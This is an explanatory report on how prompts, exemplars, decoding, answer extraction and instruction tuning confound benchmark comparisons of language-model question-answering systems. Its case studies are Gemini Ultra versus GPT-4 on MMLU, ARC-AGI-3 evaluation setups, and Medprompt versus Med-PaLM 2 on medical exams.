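# How prompt engineering and instruction tuning confound comparisons of language-model question-answering systems

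## How question-answering systems are compared, and how prompts and tuning enter the score

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. It is built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. The system also includes the prompt (the text that accompanies the question), the decoding settings that control how the model picks each word, and often a search component that fetches documents. To compare two systems, researchers run both on the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and score the answers. The gap between the scores is often partly due to differences in the prompts, the tuning or the scoring rule, though people tend to attribute it to the models themselves. A difference that affects the score but is not the one under study is called a confound.

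Benchmarks pose questions, such as when the first dinosaurs lived, in several formats. A multiple-choice benchmark supplies a few candidate answers, and the system picks a letter. Closed-book question answering provides no candidates or documents, so the model has to produce "230 million years ago" from what it learned in training. A retrieval-based system searches a collection such as Wikipedia and can cite a passage for its answer. Some of these systems retrieve passages first and take the answer from them, while others have the model answer from memory and then search for a supporting passage. Reading-comprehension benchmarks supply the passage along with the question, so the system doesn't need to search.

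### Kinds of prompt, and instruction tuning

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question, such as "Answer in a few words: when did the first dinosaurs live?" A few-shot prompt first shows several exemplars, which are worked questions with their answers, such as "When did the Second World War end? 1945", and then asks the new question. Exemplars change a model's score without changing the model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an early large model, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA without giving it documents to consult. It scored 64.3% with no exemplars, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

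Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by rewriting the exemplars. One of them concerns a man with five tennis balls who buys two cans of three. The standard few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first shows that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is 11. The model is then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys six more. It answers 27 after the standard exemplar and 9, the correct answer, after the worked one. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without exemplars by adding "Let's think step by step". That sentence raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, a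 set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Chain-of-thought prompting confounds comparisons because the size of the gain depends on the model. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, only models of around 100 billion parameters benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with the standard prompt. Switching to chain of thought can therefore widen, close or reverse the gap between two systems, even if both switch.

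Instruction tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model. It trains a pretrained model further on many tasks written as instructions with desired responses, such as a request to translate "The dog runs" into French and the response "Le chien court". In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using about ten templates for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture to produce FLAN. For each type of task they tested, they trained a separate version without any datasets of that type, and these versions still outperformed the original model on most datasets.

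Tuning a model on the benchmark's own task can change its score more than moving to a newer generation of models does. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0. Its score rose from 56.9 to 90.9, above the 85.2 of Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model that had no such training. Llama 3 8B had learned the task, including when to abstain and how the reference answers tend to be worded, so its higher score is not evidence that it is the better model in general.

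### One question from prompt to score

An evaluator comparing two systems has no standard instruction to put before each question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at how four public software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Two of the four prompts include a request to think step by step. Two libraries send no system message (a standing instruction ahead of the question), one sends a sentence about being a helpful assistant, and one uses a message that depends on the model. Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the standard error of a score in that range is about three points, so the spread was not statistically significant. Epoch AI thinks wording now matters little for reasoning models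 on benchmarks this simple, though it once mattered more. That seems plausible, since such models write out intermediate steps without being asked.

For a few-shot prompt, the evaluator also chooses which exemplars to show, how many, and their order and layout. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reordering the exemplars changed GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment classification test from 54.3% to 93.4%, although their own chain-of-thought prompts for arithmetic were robust to order.

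Decoding, the method for choosing each next word, also affects the score. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. Sampling adds randomness, in an amount set by the temperature, and the four libraries' default temperatures range from 0 to 1. An evaluator may also sample many answers to the same question and keep the most frequent, which is called self-consistency. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Kojima and colleagues report that Google's PaLM scored 43.0% with one answer per question and 70.1% with self-consistency, using the same reasoning prompt.

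The output is usually text, and a program has to extract the answer from it, using rules that differ between studies. For zero-shot arithmetic, Kojima and colleagues took the first number in the output, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a study of retrieval, takes whatever follows the last "Answer:" marker. On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can skip the text and check which option letter has the highest probability.

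The wording used to extract a final answer can determine whether a prompting method appears to help. Kojima and colleagues tested two extraction phrases on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With a phrase fitted to the answer format, the plain zero-shot prompt scored 12.7% and chain of thought 54.8%. With the generic phrase "The answer is", the plain prompt scored 54.3% and chain of thought 52.3%. Chain of thought therefore gains 42 points or loses two, depending on the phrase. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% score is presumably due to outputs that contained no usable yes or no.

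### Exact match and attribution

Finally the evaluator scores the extracted answer. For multiple choice this means comparing letters. For free text the usual measure is exact match (EM), which *SQuAD* (2016), the first version of the reading-comprehension benchmark above, defined as the percentage of answers that match any one of the reference answers exactly. Before the comparison a program normalises both strings: it puts them in lower case and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and surplus spaces. In symbols,

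$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{g\in G_i}\mathbf{1}\{n(\hat{y}_i)=n(g)\}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_i$ the system's answer to question $i$, $G_i$ the set of reference answers to it, and $n$ the normalisation. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise, and the maximum means that one match is enough. If the only reference is "230 million years ago", then "about 230 million years ago" scores zero. Normalisation can err in the other direction too: as *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a nutrition benchmark, points out, removing the article "a" makes "vitamin A" identical to "vitamin".

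Alternatively, a language model, called an LLM judge, can decide whether the answer is correct. But the judge needs its own prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording that prompt changed the rank positions of four models in 43.3% of comparisons on SQuAD answers, though with only 100 examples at a time.

Exact match ignores sources. If a system cites a passage, one can also ask about attribution: whether the passage supports the answer. The standard human measure is AIS, short for Attributable to Identified Sources. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, showed raters a question $x$, an answer $a$ and a cited passage $c$, and asked whether all the information in the answer was interpretable and whether the passage fully supported it. A rater who answers yes to both marks the answer as attributable. A system's AIS accuracy is the share of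 test questions on which most raters do so:

$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i,a_i,c_i,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the group of raters for question $i$ (five people in this study), and $h$ is 1 if the majority mark the answer as attributable and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use a reference answer, so an answer that accurately repeats a mistaken passage passes. An answer that the model produced from memory and later matched with a passage also passes, because AIS does not test citation faithfulness, the stronger condition that the model relied on the source it cites.

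AutoAIS replaces human raters with a model that checks whether the passage entails the answer to the question. The share of answers that pass is an estimate of AIS, and it correlates closely with the human ratings at the level of whole systems.

### What a comparison may aim at

In this invented example, systems A and B each answer the same test twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt.

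| | Plain prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 78 |
| System B | 74 | 79 |

B leads by four points if both systems get the plain prompt and by one if both get chain of thought. But if A's developers publish their chain-of-thought score beside B's plain score, A appears to lead by 78 to 74, because chain of thought adds eight points to A's score and turns a four-point deficit into a four-point lead. Subtracting a standard "prompt bonus" from A's score would not fix the comparison, since the gain varies by system and chain of thought adds only five points to B's score.

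*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a public leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search. Contributors may specify their own prompts, so one who tunes the prompt for a single model can change the ranking if the other models keep their default prompts.

What would the right comparison be? That depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Write $\varepsilon(M,p)$ for the score of system $M$ under prompt $p$, with everything else about the system held constant. One candidate is the score under a single fixed prompt, $\varepsilon(M,p_0)$, and most benchmarks report this. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, define two others over a set $P$ of reasonable prompts, the average and the maximum:

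$$\mathrm{AvgP}(M)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\varepsilon(M,p),\qquad \mathrm{MaxP}(M)=\max_{p\in P}\varepsilon(M,p)$$

They recommend the average score to developers presenting a new model, because it reflects robustness to wording. The maximum suits someone building one application, who can search for a good prompt and then keep it. The two scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task in their tests, two models from 2023 tied for first place with a best score of 0.74, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 over all the prompts.

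In the invented example, B beats A by four points under the fixed plain prompt, by 2.5 on the average of the two prompts, and by one when each system uses its best prompt. The published lead for A comes from none of these comparisons. A comparison of best scores allows the systems to have different prompts, but the 74 published for B is not its best score.

Among real systems, the winner can depend on the aim of the comparison. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models from 2024 on eight tasks, first with one shared prompt and then with an instruction optimised automatically for each model. The two rankings had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The exact figure deserves little weight because they did not repeat the optimisation, and with only five models, a few chance swaps change tau considerably.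 The effect also appears in newer models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below two rivals on chess puzzles before optimisation and above both afterwards.

When systems are compared by their best prompts, the scores are biased upwards, because each is the maximum of many noisy scores. The bias grows with the number of prompts tried, so if a team tests 50 prompts for its own system and two for a competitor's, prompt selection again confounds the comparison. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on fresh questions. Both systems also need a comparable prompt search.

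Giving every system the same prompt removes the mismatch in the invented example, but it does not always make the test equally fair. Brown and colleagues note that a zero-shot prompt is sometimes "unfairly hard" because it leaves the expected format unclear. A model trained on thousands of similar instructions will handle this better than one that was not. For that reason, Wei and colleagues tested FLAN's starting model with the prompts written for GPT-3, which suited an untuned model, rather than the instructions they gave FLAN. This was probably the fairer choice, but the measured gain then reflects the change of prompt as well as the tuning.

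Prompt layout alone can change which model scores higher. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared small open models on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, averaging over four wordings and four orders of the options. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no exemplars. With the same two exemplars written inline before every question, Llama's accuracy fell from about 89% to 68%, and it trailed by 16.6 points. The drop disappeared when Li and Ni presented those exemplars as earlier turns of a conversation. Averaging the results with and without exemplars would have put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hidden the reversal, so they average over wording and option order but report each number of exemplars separately. Such reversals were uncommon. Across four benchmarks, 221 of 270 pairs of models had the same clear winner with and without exemplars, and 15 of the 16 outright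 reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B.

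## Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU: chain-of-thought prompting on one side

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). This benchmark has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported a score of 90.0% for Ultra in *Introducing Gemini* and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

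GPT-4's figure came from an ordinary 5-shot prompt, with five exemplars, while Ultra's came from a method that uses 32 chains of thought per question. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also gives Ultra's score with the 5-shot prompt as 83.7%, which is 2.7 points below GPT-4's instead of 3.6 points above it. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, an account of Stanford's re-run of the benchmark, Mai and Liang object that the announcement's comparison was not controlled.

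The claim that Gemini Ultra outperforms human experts also depends on the prompting method. The MMLU paper estimates expert performance at 89.8%. Ultra scores 0.2 points above that estimate with chain-of-thought prompting and six points below it with the 5-shot prompt.

### Uncertainty-routed chain of thought

The special method, called uncertainty-routed chain of thought, combines two ways of answering. First the evaluator samples $k$ chains of thought for the same question. Each chain ends in a letter, and the evaluator counts the letters. If the most common letter has a large enough share, it becomes the answer. If not, the evaluator ignores the chains and takes the greedy answer, the letter that the model rates most likely without writing any reasoning. In symbols,

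$$\hat{y}=\begin{cases}a^{*} & \text{if } s(a^{*})\ge\tau_M\\ g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad s(a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{a_j=a\}$$

where $a_j$ is the letter at the end of chain $j$, $s(a)$ the share of chains that end in letter $a$, $a^{*}$ the letter with the largest share, and $g$ the greedy answer. The threshold $\tau_M$ differs between models. The Gemini team picked the value that worked best for each one on validation questions, which are separate from the test.

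Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains (75%) end in B, the answer is B. If only 13 (41%) end in B, the model's direct (greedy) answer is used, even if it is C. The team reasoned that when a model's chains contradict each other, they may be less accurate than its direct answer.

Routing only helps if the two ways of answering fail on different questions, and for Ultra they did. Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy answers alone, 85.0% with 32 chains alone (presumably always taking the majority answer) and 90.0% with routing. Routing differs from greedy answering only on questions where the chains agreed, so using the chains' answers there must have added six points to the score. It differs from majority voting only where the chains disagreed, so using the greedy answers there must have added five points. Five points is about 700 MMLU questions, a surprisingly large gain from answering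 without reasoning.

GPT-4 scored 87.3% with 32 chains of thought, both with and without routing. Either agreement among the chains seldom fell below the threshold, or the greedy answers used when it did were no better than the majority answers.

### The same methods on both sides

An appendix to the technical report gives both models' scores under all three methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
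|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

With this many questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.3 points, so the greedy scores are a tie. GPT-4's lead with one chain-of-thought method and its deficit with the other are both too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

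The averages over the three methods are also tied, at 86.3% each. If each model uses its best method, Ultra wins by 2.7 points. The announcement's lead of 3.6 points comes from comparing Ultra's best method with GPT-4's 5-shot prompt. This mismatch makes the lead less than a point larger than it is when both models use routing. It matters much more to anyone who wants to know how the models compare with an ordinary prompt, because it hides the fact that Ultra scores lower than GPT-4 there.

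To Google's credit, the main results table in *Gemini* shows GPT-4's 87.3% with routing next to Ultra's 90.0%, and gives the two 5-shot scores underneath. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worked out from that table that Ultra started lower than GPT-4 on the 5-shot prompt and gained more from the 32 chains.

The routed comparison gave both models the same method and tuned the threshold to each, which makes it fairer in this respect than most published comparisons. But Google's researchers devised the method, and it is the only one of the three that puts Gemini Ultra ahead. If they tried several schemes and kept the one that helped Ultra most, then 90.0% is biased upward, as any maximum is, and no one ran a comparable search for GPT-4. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs 32 written-out solutions to a multiple-choice question. Its score is a fair measure of a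 system that someone would run that way, but it is a poor guide to what a user gets from one reply.

Repeated sampling also gave Ultra an advantage elsewhere in the same report. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Ultra scored 62.4% and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8%, a gap of 5.6 points. Ultra's score used the majority answer from 32 samples per question, while GPT-4V's used a single answer. With single answers, Ultra scored 59.4%, which cuts its lead to 2.6 points. On the business questions, Ultra led GPT-4V by 62.7% to 59.3% with 32 samples but fell behind with one, scoring 56.7%. The report's tables label these methods, and the announcement used Ultra's lower MMMU score of 59.4%.

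### Stanford's re-run with common prompts

Mai and Liang wanted MMLU scores that readers could compare directly, so they tested 25 models with HELM, an open-source evaluation framework. They used all 57 subjects, the same five exemplars per subject for every model, and the same prompts for all models except the Claude models. They scored the answer letter that each model generated. MMLU's original code had compared the probabilities of the four letters instead, but many companies' APIs no longer provide those probabilities.

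Mai and Liang's scores were often close to the ones developers had reported, with gaps of up to 5.0 points. All eight closed models in their table, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average, but the 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average. Developers may have chosen prompts that suited their own models. Another possible reason is that the companies sometimes tested private snapshots, as Mai and Liang note for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so outsiders may have tested a different model.

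Gaps of this size can change how models rank. Claude 2.1 beats Qwen1.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, by 78.5% to 77.5% in the developers' figures, but loses by 73.5% to 77.4% in HELM. Chain of thought may also be partly responsible here. Google's results table lists the same 78.5% for Claude 2, the preceding version, and labels it as 5-shot with chain of thought, whereas HELM's prompt calls for only the answer letter.

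Even GPT-4's score without chain of thought depends on who measured it. OpenAI reported 86.4%, the Gemini team got 84.2% through OpenAI's API, and Mai and Liang got 82.4%. This four-point range is larger than the lead Google announced for Ultra. It also makes the comparison without chain of thought less certain. GPT-4's 2.7-point lead over Ultra in the 5-shot setting relies on OpenAI's own figure, and it nearly disappears in the greedy-decoding comparison, where Google ran both models.

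Claude 2 and Claude 3 needed altered prompts for different reasons. Anthropic's API returned an error for any Claude 2 prompt that wasn't formatted as a dialogue with labelled human and assistant turns, and the standard text wasn't. Claude 3 accepted the standard text but replied in full sentences, even though each of the five exemplars showed a single letter. Mai and Liang attributed this to its instruction-following training and added "Answer with only a single letter." Without that sentence, HELM would have marked correct answers as wrong because of their format. However, the sentence also prevents Claude 3 from writing out any reasoning before it answers.

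### Where chain of thought raises accuracy

How much chain-of-thought prompting changes a model's score depends on the questions. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on MMLU with identical prompts, once with the standard five exemplars and once with five exemplars that included reasoning. Each model generated one chain of reasoning per question. The Gemini model tested was the smaller Gemini Pro, because Ultra was not yet publicly available.

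| Model | 5-shot | 5-shot with chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5% | 79.0% | −1.5 |
| Mixtral | 68.8% | 59.6% | −9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.8% | 70.1% | +2.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.2% | 62.1% | −3.1 |

Three of the four models did worse with chain of thought. Mixtral, an open model, fell from second place to last, so the ranking changed even though every model got the same prompt. Some of its drop may come from the scoring, because the evaluators recorded C whenever their program could not find an answer in the output.

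Akter and colleagues suggest that chain of thought did little here because MMLU mostly tests knowledge. That is plausible, since writing out steps helps with arithmetic word problems but not with recalling the date of a treaty. But Ultra's total rose six points when its chains' answers replaced the greedy ones on the questions where the chains agreed, so reasoning must have helped on a good part of the test.

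Chain of thought can also fail to help on benchmarks designed to test reasoning. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to replicate the effect of "Let's think step by step". They put the average improvement in the original experiments by Kojima and colleagues at 36%, but found an average improvement of 0% across six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They tested the models on 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks, after checking the questions by hand for errors.

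With 4,500 answers under each prompt, that average is fairly precise, but the results for single models are not. Llama 3 70B's 8.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. Its 11.3-point loss on StrategyQA was, but with 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

The experiment measured the effect of adding the sentence, not the effect of reasoning. The plain prompt told models to put the final answer after a marker but let them write anything before it. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the sentence and 931 with it, so it was probably reasoning in both conditions. Vaugrante and colleagues reply that the result also holds for GPT-3.5, which often did not reason unless asked. The final version of the study, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025),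 adds the older models Vicuna and BLOOM and again finds almost no significant differences for the techniques it covers.

When comparing recent models, asking only one to think step by step probably matters less than it did in 2022, but an instruction that suppresses one model's reasoning could matter more.

### A current parallel: ARC-AGI-3

Evaluators of today's models also have to decide what happens to a model's reasoning after it is produced. ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test rather than a question-answering benchmark, shows how much can depend on this decision. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal from what happens.

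In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued for a setup that retains the reasoning and condenses long histories. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

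ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of setup. In the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the Standard setup shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

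The setup also changed how much extra reasoning helped. In the Standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including "none".

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapter in November 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the Standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's model is therefore about nine points worse in the Standard setup, although comparing its adapter score with Fable's Standard score would make it look 21 points better.

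ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists a higher score for Fable 5.2, 97.72% rather than 79%, without naming the setup. The higher score presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses only these two setups. If so, OpenAI's lead is 2.3 points when both models use the features built for them.

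## GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 on medical exams: chosen exemplars against specialist training

In 2023 many researchers assumed that a general language model needed medical training to match a specialist model on medical exam questions. The main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. One such question describes a marathon runner with rib pain and asks which muscle would be most useful in correcting the problem.

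Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, made Google's Med-PaLM 2 by instruction tuning PaLM 2, a general model, on medical questions. Its score of 86.5% was the best at the time. GPT-4, which had no such tuning, scored 81.4% with five fixed exemplars, 5.1 points lower. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then reported 90.2% for GPT-4, still without medical tuning, using a prompting method they named Medprompt. This was 3.7 points above Med-PaLM 2's score.

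### How Medprompt works

Medprompt prepares a pool of worked exemplars once, and then builds a separate prompt for each test question.

The pool comes from the benchmark's training questions, which have known answers. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, so questions with similar meanings get nearby vectors. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question. If the answer is correct, the program stores the question with its vector, reasoning and answer. If not, it discards the question, on the assumption that the reasoning can't be trusted. The program still stores faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

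For a test question $Q$ with vector $v_Q$, the program finds the five stored questions $q$ with the smallest cosine distance:

$$\mathrm{dist}(v_q,v_Q)=1-\frac{\langle v_q,v_Q\rangle}{\lVert v_q\rVert\,\lVert v_Q\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The five nearest neighbours go into the prompt with their reasoning, followed by the test question. GPT-4 answers the question five times, and the program shuffles the answer options before each run. The final answer is the one GPT-4 picks most often.

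The shuffling counters position bias, a model's tendency to favour, for example, the first option regardless of its content. In the rib question, suppose the correct answer, pectoralis minor, is option C in one run and option A in the next. A model that can answer the question picks pectoralis minor both times, but one that favours option A picks a different muscle each time, which splits its votes.

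### Which parts raised the score

Nori and colleagues added the components one at a time. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives the MedQA score after each step:

| Prompt | MedQA | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 81.7% | |
| Five random exemplars | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| The same, with reasoning written by GPT-4 | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour exemplars instead of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
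| Majority of five runs with shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 |

Reasoning made the largest difference. Nori and colleagues credit few-shot exemplars and shuffled runs with 2.2 points each. The figure for shuffled runs probably refers to a larger configuration with 20 exemplars and 11 runs, which scored 90.6%, because adding 2.2 points gives 90.6% rather than 90.2%.

The split also depends on the order in which the components were added, because their effects overlap. Majority voting might have added more than 1.8 points if it had come before the reasoning, when more errors remained. The Shapley value assigns credit more fairly by averaging a component's gain over every possible order, but it requires testing every combination of components. Nori and colleagues didn't do this, and describe their numbers as approximations.

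Nori and colleagues also compared GPT-4's reasoning with the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2's prompts. With five fixed exemplars and a single run, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the clinicians' version and 86.9% with its own. On the rib question, the clinicians' reasoning immediately identifies the one listed muscle that originates on the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's longer version starts with the internal intercostal muscles, notes that they are not among the options, and then explains how pectoralis minor could help. Nori and colleagues suggest that self-written reasoning may better suit the model's strengths and limitations. GPT-4 scored 83.9% with random exemplars and no reasoning, so the clinicians' explanations apparently did little for it.

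To check whether they had overfitted their prompt to the test questions, Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each of nine medical benchmarks and did not look at it until the end. GPT-4 with Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the held-out ones. Some of the held-out sets are tiny (20 questions for medical genetics), but a large overfit would probably have shown up. The check covers only the choice of prompt, so it can't show whether GPT-4 had been trained on the questions, which Nori and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

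Medprompt did not depend on anything specific to medicine. On eight further datasets, covering subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, it beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical benchmarks.

### How fair the comparison was

Medprompt does not change the model's weights, but it still uses supervision. It needs the correct answers to the training questions, both to filter the model's reasoning and to show in the exemplars. Med-PaLM 2 was also tuned on MedQA's training set, which Singhal and colleagues count as 10,178 questions. The comparison was therefore partly between two ways of using the same labelled questions, in the prompt or in the weights.

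This objection matters less than it appears to, because GPT-4 scored 86.9%, level with Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, in a single run with five fixed exemplars and reasoning it generated itself. That result is arguably better evidence for the general model than the 90.2%, since it needs only a handful of labelled questions.

Other differences favoured Med-PaLM 2. Google reported the best result from several prompting strategies on each benchmark, while Nori and colleagues used one strategy throughout. On PubMedQA, which asks whether a research abstract supports a claim, Med-PaLM 2 scored 75.0% with Google's main method and 81.8% after a further prompt search on development questions. Its 86.5% on MedQA came from a version tuned on that benchmark alone. The version tuned on the full medical mixture scored 85.4% with ensemble refinement. In this method, the model generates 11 chains of thought for each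 question, then uses them all as input to generate 33 refined answers, and the most common answer is selected. That takes 44 generations per question, against five for Medprompt.

GPT-4 with Medprompt matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine benchmarks. They were effectively tied on PubMedQA (82.0% against 81.8%) and professional medicine (95.2% each).

But Nori and colleagues took Med-PaLM 2's scores from Google's papers, so the comparison cannot show what Medprompt would have done for Med-PaLM 2. The closest matches between the two models on MedQA are these:

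| Prompt | GPT-4 | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars, answers only | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Exemplars with clinicians' reasoning | 83.8% (one run) | 83.7% (vote over 11 runs) |
| Most elaborate method | 90.2% (Medprompt) | 85.4% (ensemble refinement) |

Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the first two rows are ties. Med-PaLM 2's original lead of 5.1 points came from comparing its best result with GPT-4's result on a five-exemplar prompt. When both models used five exemplars, GPT-4 was already slightly ahead.

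GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI tuned it for chat, had also scored 86.1% on MedQA with five exemplars, 0.4 points (about five questions) below Med-PaLM 2's best. OpenAI never offered this version as a product, but its score was available in April 2023, so the argument that leading on MedQA required medical training was already weak before Medprompt.

Medprompt's gain also needs a correction. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4, while the Medprompt experiments ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. In the step-by-step results, the model scored 83.9% with five random exemplars, presumably on Turbo. If so, about 2.5 of the 8.8 points between 81.4% and 90.2% came from the newer model or from different exemplars, and 6.3 from the rest of the method.

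The evidence therefore supports the claim that a general model could lead on these exams without medical tuning. Determining whether the tuning helped Med-PaLM 2 requires a different comparison, between that model and its own starting model.

### Choosing and ordering exemplars

Medprompt took its nearest-neighbour step from earlier work on GPT-3. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew five random sets of exemplars for a sentiment classification task and got accuracies between 86.9% and 95.8%. They then tried choosing exemplars by similarity. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-3 reached 46.0% exact match with the ten nearest training questions as exemplars and 31.0% with the ten farthest. (They did not test whether selection also improves attribution.)

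Similar exemplars can reveal the answer if the embedding model that retrieves them has learned the task. Liu and colleagues tested this on film reviews by skipping GPT-3 and copying the majority label of the retrieved exemplars. Copying scored 50.2%, no better than guessing, while GPT-3 scored 92.0% with exemplars retrieved in the same way. But when they used an embedding model tuned on sentiment data, copying alone scored 92.5%.

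The order of the exemplars also matters. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four exemplars for a sentiment task on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. With the bad orders, the models mostly gave the same label to everything. Larger models' accuracy varied less on this task, but not on every other task.

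Good orders of the few-shot examples did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on one with 0.8 billion. The rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. So if an evaluator gives two models the same few-shot prompt, the order may suit one of them and not the other.

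The effect is smaller in more recent models but persists. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, mostly small open ones plus GPT-5-nano, with ten sets of exemplars in ten orders each. Accuracy varied with the order by a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average, and with the choice of exemplars by 2.3. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than choice (2.3 against 2.0). Shifts of this size could easily reverse GPT-4's 1.7-point lead over Med-PaLM 2 with five exemplars. Testing candidate orders on development questions could identify a near-optimal one, but the best order for one mathematics benchmark did no better than a random order on another.

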